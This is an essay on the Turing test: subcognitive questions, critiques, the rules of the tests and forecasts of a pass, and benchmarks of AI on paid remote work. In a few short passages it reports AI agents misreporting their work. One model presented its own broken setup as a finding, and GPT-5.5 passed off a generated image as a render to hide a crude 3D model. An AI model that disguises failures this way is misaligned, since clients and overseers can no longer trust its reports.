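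French would have the judge unmask a machine by asking "subcognitive" questions, which depend on associations that people form over a lifetime without noticing. For example, the judge could ask the witness to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a name a child might give a teddy bear. French expects people to find "Flugblogs" awful because it calls up "ugh", "blob" and "bog", and "Flugly" rather sweet because it is close to "snugly" and "cuddly". The judge could also use ordinary words, asking the witness to rate pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places.

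Before the test, the judge asks ordinary people fifty to a hundred of these rating questions and averages their answers. In the test, the witness whose ratings are closer to those averages is almost certainly the human. French believed that a machine could match them only if it had lived as people do, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he added that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the witnesses.

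French (1990) thought that banning the questions wouldn't help, because ordinary questions draw on the same associations. He therefore expected any attempt to make the test measure general intelligence to fail, and proposed studying abilities such as learning, generalising and making analogies instead.

Turney (2002) replied in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* that a computer without a body could answer such questions using statistics about words. People's writing reflects their experience, so a program can pick up some of their associations by counting which words appear together on web pages. Critics answered that his program failed on simple cases because it ignored context. Language models learn far more from text than Turney's program did, and in the San Diego experiments, questions about human experience were among the least useful to judges. But no judge there used French's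 method of polling people beforehand and comparing ratings. The Finnish model's unconvincing answers about fear on a climb give French's argument some support.

Even if French is right, his argument weakens the evidence from a failure much more than the evidence from a pass. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that his questions expose nine in ten of the machines that would otherwise have passed the two-hour test, whether competent or not. Then 8% of competent machines and 0.5% of mimics pass. The ratio is still 16, so a pass still raises the probability of competence from 20% to 80%, while a failure lowers it only to about 19%. The test would miss most intelligent machines, but a pass would still be strong evidence of intelligence.

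### Being humanlike and being intelligent

Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how human a witness seems, and their results show that this can differ greatly from intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate but didn't make the model any better at law or mathematics. The gap is likely to widen as machines overtake people in more subjects, because passing will require them to hide more of what they can do.

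Still, playing the part takes some ability, because a model has to understand the instruction and apply it to whatever a stranger types. No such prompt could have helped ELIZA. A humanlike performance is therefore evidence of some competence, but beyond a certain point a higher score adds little evidence. Winning 73% of games isn't a sign of greater intelligence than winning 50%.

Marcus quotes Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who wrote in 1995 that passing the test "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". Even if they are right, a pass can still be evidence of intelligence as long as the machine wasn't built specifically to pass, just as a thermometer reading is useful as long as nobody heats the bulb to raise it.

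People who make passing the test their goal do find ways to raise the pass rate without making the machine more intelligent. Millière blames Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, for holding back AI. Maudlin compares the problem to judging fruit. A quick look in a grocery shop is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing fakes. In the invented example, work aimed at passing raises the mimics' pass rate. Keeping the best of several prompts, as the San Diego researchers did, is reasonable if you want to know whether a machine can pass, but it weakens the pass as evidence of anything else.

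### Gullible judges

Marcus calls the Turing test a test of "human gullibility" and says he wouldn't care much even about a stronger pass. He thinks Goostman and GPT-4.5 both exploited the ELIZA effect.

Communications of the ACM reports that speakers at a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 largely agreed. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". The philosopher Peter Millican thought that the chatbot ELIZA had "somewhat undermined" the test by showing how easy people are to deceive. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some human intellectual operations.

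Judges' gullibility explains a pass in a three-party test less well than these remarks suggest, because a judge who trusts both witnesses has no reason to favour either. Judges who had to compare ELIZA with a person usually chose the person as the human, whereas ELIZA's admirers in the 1960s were not making that comparison.

Marcus's two complaints also don't fit together well. He objects that no machine has fooled a trained judge for hours, which suggests that doing so would mean something. He also thinks current systems lack reasoning, planning and common sense, but an expert could test for these in a long conversation, and a machine without them should fail. The alternative Marcus prefers would also judge a machine by its answers, so he seems to object to impersonation and weak judges more than to inferring intelligence from behaviour.

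Dillon's point is harder to answer. For some tasks, a perfect imitation is as good as the real thing. A machine that imitates someone proving a theorem, for example, has to produce a proof. But the witness can instead imitate someone who cannot prove theorems, or claim ignorance of anything else a person might plausibly not know, just as Turing's own witness declines to write a sonnet.

### What Rapaport means by passing

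The computer scientist William Rapaport argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that the question of whether language models have passed "the" Turing test is badly formed, because there are only various Turing-like tests. He would rather ask whether a system has consistently passed many of them before many judges.

He distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly chat and doesn't notice or care that the partner is a machine. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for things that intelligence requires. He thinks the public has in effect already passed language models, while the experts have not. He treats a pass as the judge's response to the machine's output, much as a win in a cooking contest depends on the judges' tastes. On this account, Turing's test was always about how we would react to machines that seem intelligent.

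Rapaport is right that nobody can say whether a machine passed unless they name the test and the judges. But his cooking comparison goes too far. Crediting a machine with knowledge it lacks is a mistake, unlike hating blue cheese. Rapaport himself was impressed by a Google summary until he discovered that it had merged two men named David Alan Grier, an actor and a professor. He also warns judges against credulity, which he would have little reason to do if intelligence were only a matter of the judge's opinion.

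He also lists eighteen things an incredulous judge might look for, including memory, the ability to revise beliefs, concern for truth, and initiative. He thinks models lack many of them, but warns that the models improve almost daily and that parts of the list may be out of date. For example, he says there is no evidence that models can make plans for themselves to carry out, which is probably out of date. In a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues say that coding agents can draft features and fix bugs on their own, though usually only after a user sets the task.

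Rapaport's doubts about explanations matter more for the Turing test, because Turing's examiner asks the machine why it chose its words. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how Fortnow knew that this was the real reason and not just another piece of likely text. People with divided brain hemispheres sometimes invent reasons for their actions, and Rapaport suspects that the rest of us may too. So a good answer shows that a machine can justify a choice, which is a useful ability, but not how it made the choice.

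### What a short pass supports and what a long one would add

A five-minute pass before ordinary judges is evidence that a machine can write casually, keep up a character over several messages and answer everyday questions about as plausibly as a person. The fifteen-minute games extend this to conversations of about twenty messages. Neither is a good measure of ability in science or careful reasoning, because judges seldom tested them. A model may well be good at both, but showing that would take other evidence.

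In two hours, an expert judge could pose a new problem and return to it an hour later in different words. The judge could also teach the witness an invented game, see whether it learns from its mistakes, and ask it to defend an earlier answer. Passing under that kind of questioning would be evidence of reasoning, memory and learning across whatever subjects the judge chose.

But the extra time would help much less if the human witness knew little, because a machine playing an ignorant teenager could plead ignorance for two hours as easily as for five minutes. To get the mimics' pass rate down to about 5%, the organisers would have to choose knowledgeable human witnesses, so that dodging a hard question counted against the machine. The Samotsvety forecasters' demanding human standard partly meets this requirement.

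Passing even a long Turing test would not show that a machine can do work that takes weeks or requires more than a keyboard. It would also be no evidence that the machine is honest, since a machine passes by deceiving the judge about what it is.

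## Forecasts of a pass and the rules they depend on

Forecasts of when a machine will pass the Turing test differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different tests in mind. One forecast is for a five-minute chat, another for a contest with at least 72 hours of questioning. A machine could pass the short test many years before the long one, so forecasters who name very different dates may all be right.

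Five sets of rules come up most often. Turing made a prediction in 1950. The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal worth $25,000, according to the University of Exeter's page on the 2011 contest, *Loebner Prize*. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and he set out the rules in detail in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) is a forecasting question about a test with expert judges. The Samotsvety group wrote its own definition for its January 2023 forecast.

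| Test | Length | Judges | Human witnesses | Medium | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's prediction | 5 minutes | Average people | One per game | Typed text | Judges are right at most 70% of the time |
| Loebner silver medal | 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year | A panel | One per game | Text | The machine fools half the judges |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, picked by a committee | Three, unknown to the judges | Instant messages | Two of three judges call the machine human, and it ranks level with or above two of the three witnesses |
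| Metaculus long test | At least 2 hours without a break | Experts on AI and its failures | Experts on the same | Any, if it allows natural language | Half the judges rate the machine above a fifth of the witnesses |
| Samotsvety's definition | Not stated | People trying in earnest to unmask the machine | In the top 5% for general knowledge, with experts to consult | Not stated | Half the judges rate the machine above a third of the witnesses |

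### Turing's two dates

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, takes the pass mark from Turing's question whether judges would be wrong as often as when a man imitates a woman, rather than from the 70% figure. Organisers who follow this rule also have to run the man-and-woman game, as the New Zealand team did. Their judges were wrong 57% of the time in that game. GPT-4.5's 73% in San Diego would beat that mark and LLaMa's 56% would fall just short, though the comparison is rough at best because the games had different players and judges.

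Turing gave a much later date in his BBC discussion of January 1952, saying it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", as the mathematician Max Newman put it. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts this in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* and calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass around 2000.

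She has a point, because on Copeland's reading a machine that fools three judges in ten hasn't passed. But the two dates are still hard to reconcile, because the 1950 game also barred no questions, and a machine that fools three judges in ten surely has some chance. Turing may have had much longer questioning in mind, or become more cautious. The second estimate probably wasn't careless, since the speakers read from prepared scripts and Turing had changed his more than anyone else. On that estimate, a machine would have no chance in an unrestricted test before 2052, more than twenty years after Kurzweil's date.

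### The Loebner Prize and the question that outlived it

The organisers of the Loebner Prize kept changing its rules, so "the Loebner standard" is vaguer than it sounds. For the first contest, the prize committee limited both the topic and the tenor of the conversations to give the computers a chance. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, written by one of the contest's referees, calls both limits "quite problematic". The winning program fooled half its judges, the same proportion that the silver medal later required, but its topic was "whimsical conversation", in which a reply that makes no sense can pass for a joke.

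*Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* reports that at the 2008 contest in Reading, judges talked to one partner at a time in the preliminary round and played Turing's five-minute, three-party game in the final. By 2019, the contest's last year, members of the public rated the chatbots and there were no human witnesses, so no program could have passed a Turing test there. Every year the organisers gave a bronze medal to the most humanlike program, however unconvincing it was. The medal came with $4,000 in 2011.

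A long-running Metaculus question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, a single system that meets four conditions. One is that it can reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a contest that is now over. Another is a score of 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. That seems right, since only the Turing test has a judge who can follow up a weak reply. In October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave such a system an even chance of arriving by 2028, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

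On the numbers alone, GPT-4.5 met the silver medal's standard in San Diego. People can disagree about whether undergraduates making small talk are the judges the question's author had in mind, and about what "reliably" requires.

On a related Metaculus question, only 41 forecasters have predicted how long after a pass of the silver test someone will develop AGI. In October 2025 the median was 1.3 years, and half of the forecasts fell between about 1.1 and 2.8 years. If the San Diego result of March 2025 counts as the pass, the median implies AGI around July 2026, and the upper end of that range implies early 2028. People who expected so short a gap must have thought that only a nearly general machine could pass. They probably didn't expect a machine to pass with a persona prompt and five minutes of small talk.

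### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

Under the bet's rules, each of the three judges interviews the machine and three human witnesses separately, for two hours each. That makes 24 hours of questioning in one trial, and a full session has at least three trials. All four candidates may invent their life histories. The rules define a human as someone who has no help from machine intelligence, not even from an external computer. This definition seems to stop the witnesses from looking things up and the judges from asking another AI for its opinion.

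The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. When asked in 2014 whether the chatbot Eugene Goostman had settled the bet, Kapor replied "Not at all". Kurzweil wasn't impressed either, and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that a machine could not talk convincingly about human experience without having any, because people's bodies, senses and feelings shape what they think and say. He also argued that most of what people know is tacit and unwritten, so a machine cannot get it by reading. A machine that had scanned a library would be like an idiot savant, and a smart judge "bent on exposing it" would notice the gaps in its knowledge. He added that AI researchers had a long record of overpromising.

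In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil agreed that most experience is not book learning, but he expected machines to have bodies, real or virtual, and to learn by dealing with people. He expected engineers to copy the brain's methods, including those it uses to handle emotion, and thought they would have time because the power of information technology was doubling every year. He also conceded that the test is biased against the machine. Defending an invented life is harder than remembering a real one, so a machine would "need to surpass native human intelligence" to pass. If he is right, human-level machines will exist for some time before one passes the test and wins him the bet.

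Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil foresaw how machines would pass the short tests. Language models learned to talk about human life mainly from text, which Kapor thought impossible and which was only part of Kurzweil's plan. The San Diego judges did poorly when they asked about human experience, which counts against Kapor's main argument, but he was talking about a determined judge with two hours.

### What it takes to clear the threshold

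Under Samotsvety's definition, the machine passes if half the judges rank it above a third of the human witnesses. With three witnesses, it passes if half the judges rank it third of four, even if all the others rank it last.

If the machine imitates people perfectly, the judges can only guess. A guessing judge is equally likely to put the machine in any of the four places, and three of those places are good enough. The machine therefore succeeds with a given judge three times in four, and it needs to succeed with only half the judges. With ten judges guessing independently, it would pass about 98% of the time.

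The low threshold helps a perfect imitator, which would fail about half the time through bad luck if it had to finish in the top half. But it also lets imperfect imitators through. A machine still passes if half the judges correctly pick it out as the least human candidate, twice as many as would by guessing.

The number of witnesses matters too. With a single witness, half the judges have to rank the machine above that person, which is the San Diego game with a pass mark of 50%. With four witnesses, the machine has to beat two of them, and a judge who guessed would rank it high enough three times in five. With five witnesses, the Metaculus test has an even lower threshold than Samotsvety's, because the machine has to beat only one of them, which would happen five times in six if the judge guessed. Both tests are hard because of the quality of the people taking part and, in the Metaculus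 test, the two hours of questioning.

The bet has a stricter threshold. At least two of the three judges must call the machine human. Each judge also ranks all four candidates, and the machine's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three witnesses. If each judge calls only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the requirement to convince two judges is the same as Samotsvety's threshold for a panel of this size. The ranking rule comes on top of that, and it changes some of the results:

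| Where the three judges place the machine | Samotsvety's threshold | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Third, third, third | Passes | Fails |
| Third, third, last | Passes | Fails |
| Second, second, last | Passes | Passes |
| First, last, last | Fails | Fails |

With three guessing judges, a perfect imitator would pass Samotsvety's threshold in 27 of 32 trials (84%), but the bet's threshold in only 9 of 16 (56%). In half of trials, its median place is first or second. This is always enough to pass the bet's threshold, because two witnesses could have better medians only if each took first place with two judges, and three judges award only three first places. In another sixteenth of trials, its median place is third, but it still passes because the judges disagree so much that only one witness has a better median.

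Kurzweil's published rules also don't specify how many of a session's three trials the machine must win. A perfect imitator would succeed 18% of the time if it had to win all three, and 92% of the time if it needed only one. The committee running the test could therefore decide the bet by choosing the number of wins required, even if nobody disputed how well the machine talks.

### The forecasts

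The largest organised forecast comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described by Hadshar, which included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Barnett (2020) posted a question on Metaculus about the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* On Manifold, people trade play money on the same bet in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* In Manifold's *AGI When?*, they forecast the year in which a system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial test.

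| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | One system passes a two-hour adversarial test and meets three other criteria | 2060 (median) |
| Tournament experts | October 2022 | The same | 2046 (median) |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Someone develops a system able to pass its test | 31% by 2030; 50% by 2041 (averages) |
| Manifold | July 2025 | The bet's organisers announce that Kurzweil has won | 60% |
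| Metaculus | October 2025 | A machine passes the bet's test before 2030 | 85% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | A machine passes the long, informed, adversarial test | May 2029 (median) |
| Manifold | May 2026 | A system exists that could pass a high-quality test | 2046 (average) |

The tournament's dates are for a system that passes the Turing test and also answers questions in many fields, solves programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Passing the test is only one of these four criteria, so the forecasters may have expected a pass well before 2060 or 2046. The forecasters were also very unsure. The superforecasters' 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120. They submitted their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

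In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap machines that could fully replace human labour or something that would change the economy as much. Yet they gave even odds that a machine would meet the four criteria by 2060. They evidently did not expect a machine that passes a two-hour test to be able to do everyone's job. Hadshar warns that the answers in this survey were inconsistent in other ways, and the forecasters got no reward for accuracy.

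Samotsvety's figures average the forecasts of eight people, which Yagudin and colleagues list individually. The eight put the chance of AGI by 2030 at between 20% and 40%. Six of them gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2039 or sooner, while the other two chose 2050 and 2060, which makes the average 2041. The group had previously given a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years. It attributed the change to more time to think, more attention to AI's year-by-year progress, and experience with the latest systems. The forecast also depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan.

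The Metaculus forecasters' median date for a pass on the long test moved from 10 March 2029 in August 2025 to 11 April 2029 in September and 10 May 2029 in October. The expected wait therefore stayed about the same over those two months.

Manifold's average moved much further, from 2032 in December 2025 to 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. The average is a poor guide to the most likely date, because any later year, or no pass at all, counts as the end of the market's range, around 2050. One trader noticed that the probabilities up to 2029 added up to 62% when the headline year was 2031. An average of 2046 would result if about four-fifths of the probability were on the end of the range and the rest were on 2030. AI systems did not get worse between December and May, so the jump probably reflects how people traded, or how they expected the market to resolve, more than what machines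 can do.

### Whether anyone will hold the test

Of these forecasts, only Turing's 1950 prediction has clearly come true, though late. Nobody appears to have published results from a two-hour test with expert judges or held a session under the bet's rules.

A forecast that a machine *will have passed* by a certain date combines how likely it is that a capable machine will exist with how likely it is that someone will test it properly. A forecaster who says 55% may be 90% sure of the machine and 61% sure of the test, or 60% sure of the machine and 92% sure of the test. The same forecast can therefore reflect very different views about AI.

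In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the bet's test before 2030. For the long, informed, adversarial test, they gave a 50% chance of a pass by May 2029 and 75% by October 2033, which implies a little over 50% by the end of 2029. Both tests involve two hours of questioning, and the bet's threshold is harder to meet. The second test has expert judges and expert witnesses, which may account for the whole gap. But a foundation has also committed to holding a final session of the bet's test in 2029, while nobody has to organise the other test. Different people also answered the two questions, 525 for one and 175 for the other.

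A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* asked when the tests would take place, and another replied that there probably weren't any planned. A third said the organisers of Kurzweil's bet seem committed to one in 2029, but argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. That trader thought Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules even if machines are clever enough by then. One of the two bettors might also concede without a test.

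The worry about lying seems overstated for short tests, where a prompt was enough to get models to pose as people. LLaMa, one of the models that passed in San Diego, is openly available, so someone who wanted a better impostor could train one without its developer's help. The worry seems more justified for a two-hour test with an expert, because a company that trains its models to be helpful and to say they are machines has little reason to spend money on one that can keep up a false life story under cross-examination. The bet's rules require Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation to supply the machine, so someone would have to find or build one.

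Forecasts about what a machine *could* do avoid these problems. Samotsvety's forecast and Manifold's *AGI When?* are both worded this way. But if no test is held, somebody has to decide whether the machine would have passed.

### Reading a definition "in spirit"

Samotsvety had its forecasters follow the spirit of the definition because of "annoying edge cases". Judges may still identify a highly capable machine, perhaps by a trivial habit of speech, so a literal forecast could be too late as a forecast of AGI. It could also be too early, because a fairly weak machine may pass if half the judges rank it just above one person.

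But the instruction makes the forecasts hard to compare. When one member says 20% by 2030 and another says 40%, they may disagree about how fast AI will improve, or they may have different ideas of the spirit. The forecasts will also be hard to score. If machines do most office work at the end of 2030 but an expert can still unmask them within an hour, the two members could reasonably disagree about whether AGI has arrived, and the definition would not settle the argument. The group earned its reputation mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. Without an agreed way to resolve the AGI question, nobody can use it to check whether the group's skill carries over to AI.

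Kurzweil and Kapor also allowed the rules of their bet to change if they prove unfair, unworkable, inconsistent, or contrary to Turing's intent of identifying human-level intelligence. If the two men are no longer available to agree on a change, a committee decides, with one member representing each side and a neutral third. Metaculus leaves such decisions to its administrators.

The tournament's organisers also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by 2030. Anyone will be able to check that forecast, although strictly speaking it is about Bostrom's opinion.

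## Whether a machine that passes can do paid work

In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Jones and Bergen call the test "a measure of substitutability", because it measures whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They argue that machines that can do this in conversation could automate jobs by taking over people's social and economic functions.

The claim is most convincing for remote work, where a worker receives instructions on a screen and sends back messages and files. Turing's judge can't demand practical demonstrations, but he can ask for written work and assess it directly. Given an afternoon, he could request a contract clause, a budget or a short program, criticise the result and ask for a better version, much as a client would. If no such judge could tell the machine from a competent professional, then no client who dealt with it by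 text could either, and the machine could do any work that can be completed by text in an afternoon.

As in any hard version of the test, the human witness has to be good at the work. To cover remote work in general, the organisers would have to repeat the test with accountants, translators, programmers and so on. The short games that language models have passed were far less demanding than this.

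### Jobs that consist of conversation

Passing a short Turing test should matter most for jobs that consist largely of short conversations, such as customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during text chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best agents gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The agents still decided what to send, so the study shows that a model's suggested replies are worth money to a support department, but not that the model could handle the chats alone.

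Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, came closer to testing whether AI can replace workers. They randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after thirty days. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions, so the AI replaced them only in conducting interviews.

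Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI. They knew it was a machine, so its usefulness didn't depend on fooling them. "Substitutability" therefore covers two abilities: doing a job as well as a person, which is what employers mostly pay for, and doing it without anyone noticing the change, which is what the Turing test measures.

### How much of a job a machine can cover

Most jobs include more than conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of a radiologist. An AI may read mammograms better than she does, but the US government's occupational database lists twenty-six other tasks for her job, including comforting worried patients and planning care with other doctors. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task.

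That count predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what machines can do now. Jobs are still bundles of tasks, so automating one task needn't eliminate an occupation, but it can reduce the number of people employed in it. If five radiologists each spent a fifth of their time reading scans, a hospital that automated that task could share the remaining work among four.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

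Two groups published large tests of paid work in October 2025, about six months after the San Diego preprint. Both tests measure capability, meaning what a machine can do when given a task, but not whether firms use it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that can operate a computer by themselves, on 240 projects taken mostly from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include product design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Each has a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals typically charged $200 and spent 11.5 hours on a project, but a few very large projects raise the averages to $633 and 29 hours.

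Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5, which won 59% of its fifteen-minute games in San Diego, completed 1.7%. This is probably the clearest evidence that a machine can pass a short Turing test without being able to replace a remote worker. GPT-5 could still be useful, since a tool that cannot finish a project may save a professional hours of work.

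Scores have since risen very quickly. The July 2026 figure below comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), published by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Model | Projects completed to a client's standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
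| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score has doubled about every three months and can double only once more. Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the agents tested at launch could spend at most $30 per project. By July the limit for Fable 5 was $150, and the agents had up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it makes the comparison with the launch score of 2.5% less exact.

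The evaluators' reported agreement of 94.4% is also weaker evidence of reliable judgment than it seems. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, because they would both reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

Completing 41% of these projects doesn't mean automating 41% of remote work, because the projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers also left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and those whose results take a long time to judge.

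*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, covered more ordinary office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a human and a machine. This resembles the three-party Turing test, except that the judge picks the better work instead of identifying the human.

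At launch, judges rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score somewhat above 50%. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, which suggests that taste affects many of the verdicts. The judges may also have recognised some of the models, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

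GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor to the benchmark, with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on this version, but the gain is hard to interpret without a starting score.

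GPT-5.2, which matched experts on GDPval, completed only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. These freelance projects are longer than GDPval's tasks and include more 3D models, video and other formats that models handle badly. GDPval's prompts also contain all the context a worker needs, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that removing some of it made models do worse. In real jobs, finding out what the client or manager wants is often a large part of the work.

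In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider the tasks in both tests too self-contained for a high score to imply that a machine could take over a whole profession. Their employer, Epoch, therefore tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements they would set for an employee, and that every piece of work would have needed revision or been discarded. In a pilot experiment, one model set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

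Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard for an employee at a small research organisation, including the model that completes 41% of freelance projects.

### Getting twenty steps right

A chat is short, and mistakes in it don't always matter. If a machine makes a serious mistake in one message out of twenty, it has an 81% chance of getting through a five-minute game of about four replies without making any. A mistake might even help it pass, since people also misremember things and make typing errors. But a wrong number in a spreadsheet is still an error, even if a person could have made the same one.

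A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of jobs that have twenty steps and require all of them to go right (0.95<sup>20</sup>). At 99% per step it will finish 82%, and to finish nine jobs in ten it needs about 99.5%. A machine can therefore get much better at work without any visible change in a short conversation.

The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a mistake. If the machine fixed half of its errors, its success rate per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and it would finish 60% of the jobs. This is probably why adding an agent to criticise drafts helped in the freelance tests.

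OpenAI's agents appear to do better on longer tasks than the simple formula predicts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for its own research work in October 2026. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. If a six-hour task were two three-hour tasks in a row, each with a 46% chance of success, the agents would complete 21% of them.

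The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on the longer freelance projects. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of their attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of their attempts to write software for serving models. The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the number of steps. A judge who makes small talk in a Turing test will learn little about which kinds of task a machine can do or how many steps it can complete.

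Employers also need consistency. In a test on real spreadsheets and financial reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. This measure is stricter than average accuracy because one wrong answer in five attempts counts as a failure. A machine with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would get about the same score.

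### Work outside the chat window

Witnesses in a Turing test use only a text box, whereas a remote worker spends much of the day in other programs. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupt or unusable files and 36% were incomplete. In one typical failure, an agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Agents have become better at using software, but they can also cover up their failures. In July 2026 the evaluators looked at a project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would not have seen the problem.

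AI cannot yet reliably judge whether a project is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge overstated success two- to threefold, accepting 18% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6%, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center's explanation is that judging requires opening and examining files in professional software, which is what agents do worst.

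### The cost of trying and checking

Using a cheap machine can cost more than hiring a person, because someone still has to check the machine's work. Suppose a freelancer charges $40 for a task. A model can attempt it for $2 and succeeds half the time, and when it fails, the client pays the freelancer to do it. If checking costs $10, the expected total is $2 + $10 + half of $40, or $32, which is $8 less than hiring the freelancer from the start. If checking costs $25, the expected total is $47, which is $7 more.

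In general, trying the machine first saves money if

attempt + check < success rate × human price.

In the example, the right-hand side is $20. Making the $2 attempt free barely changes the result, but halving the cost of checking changes it a lot.

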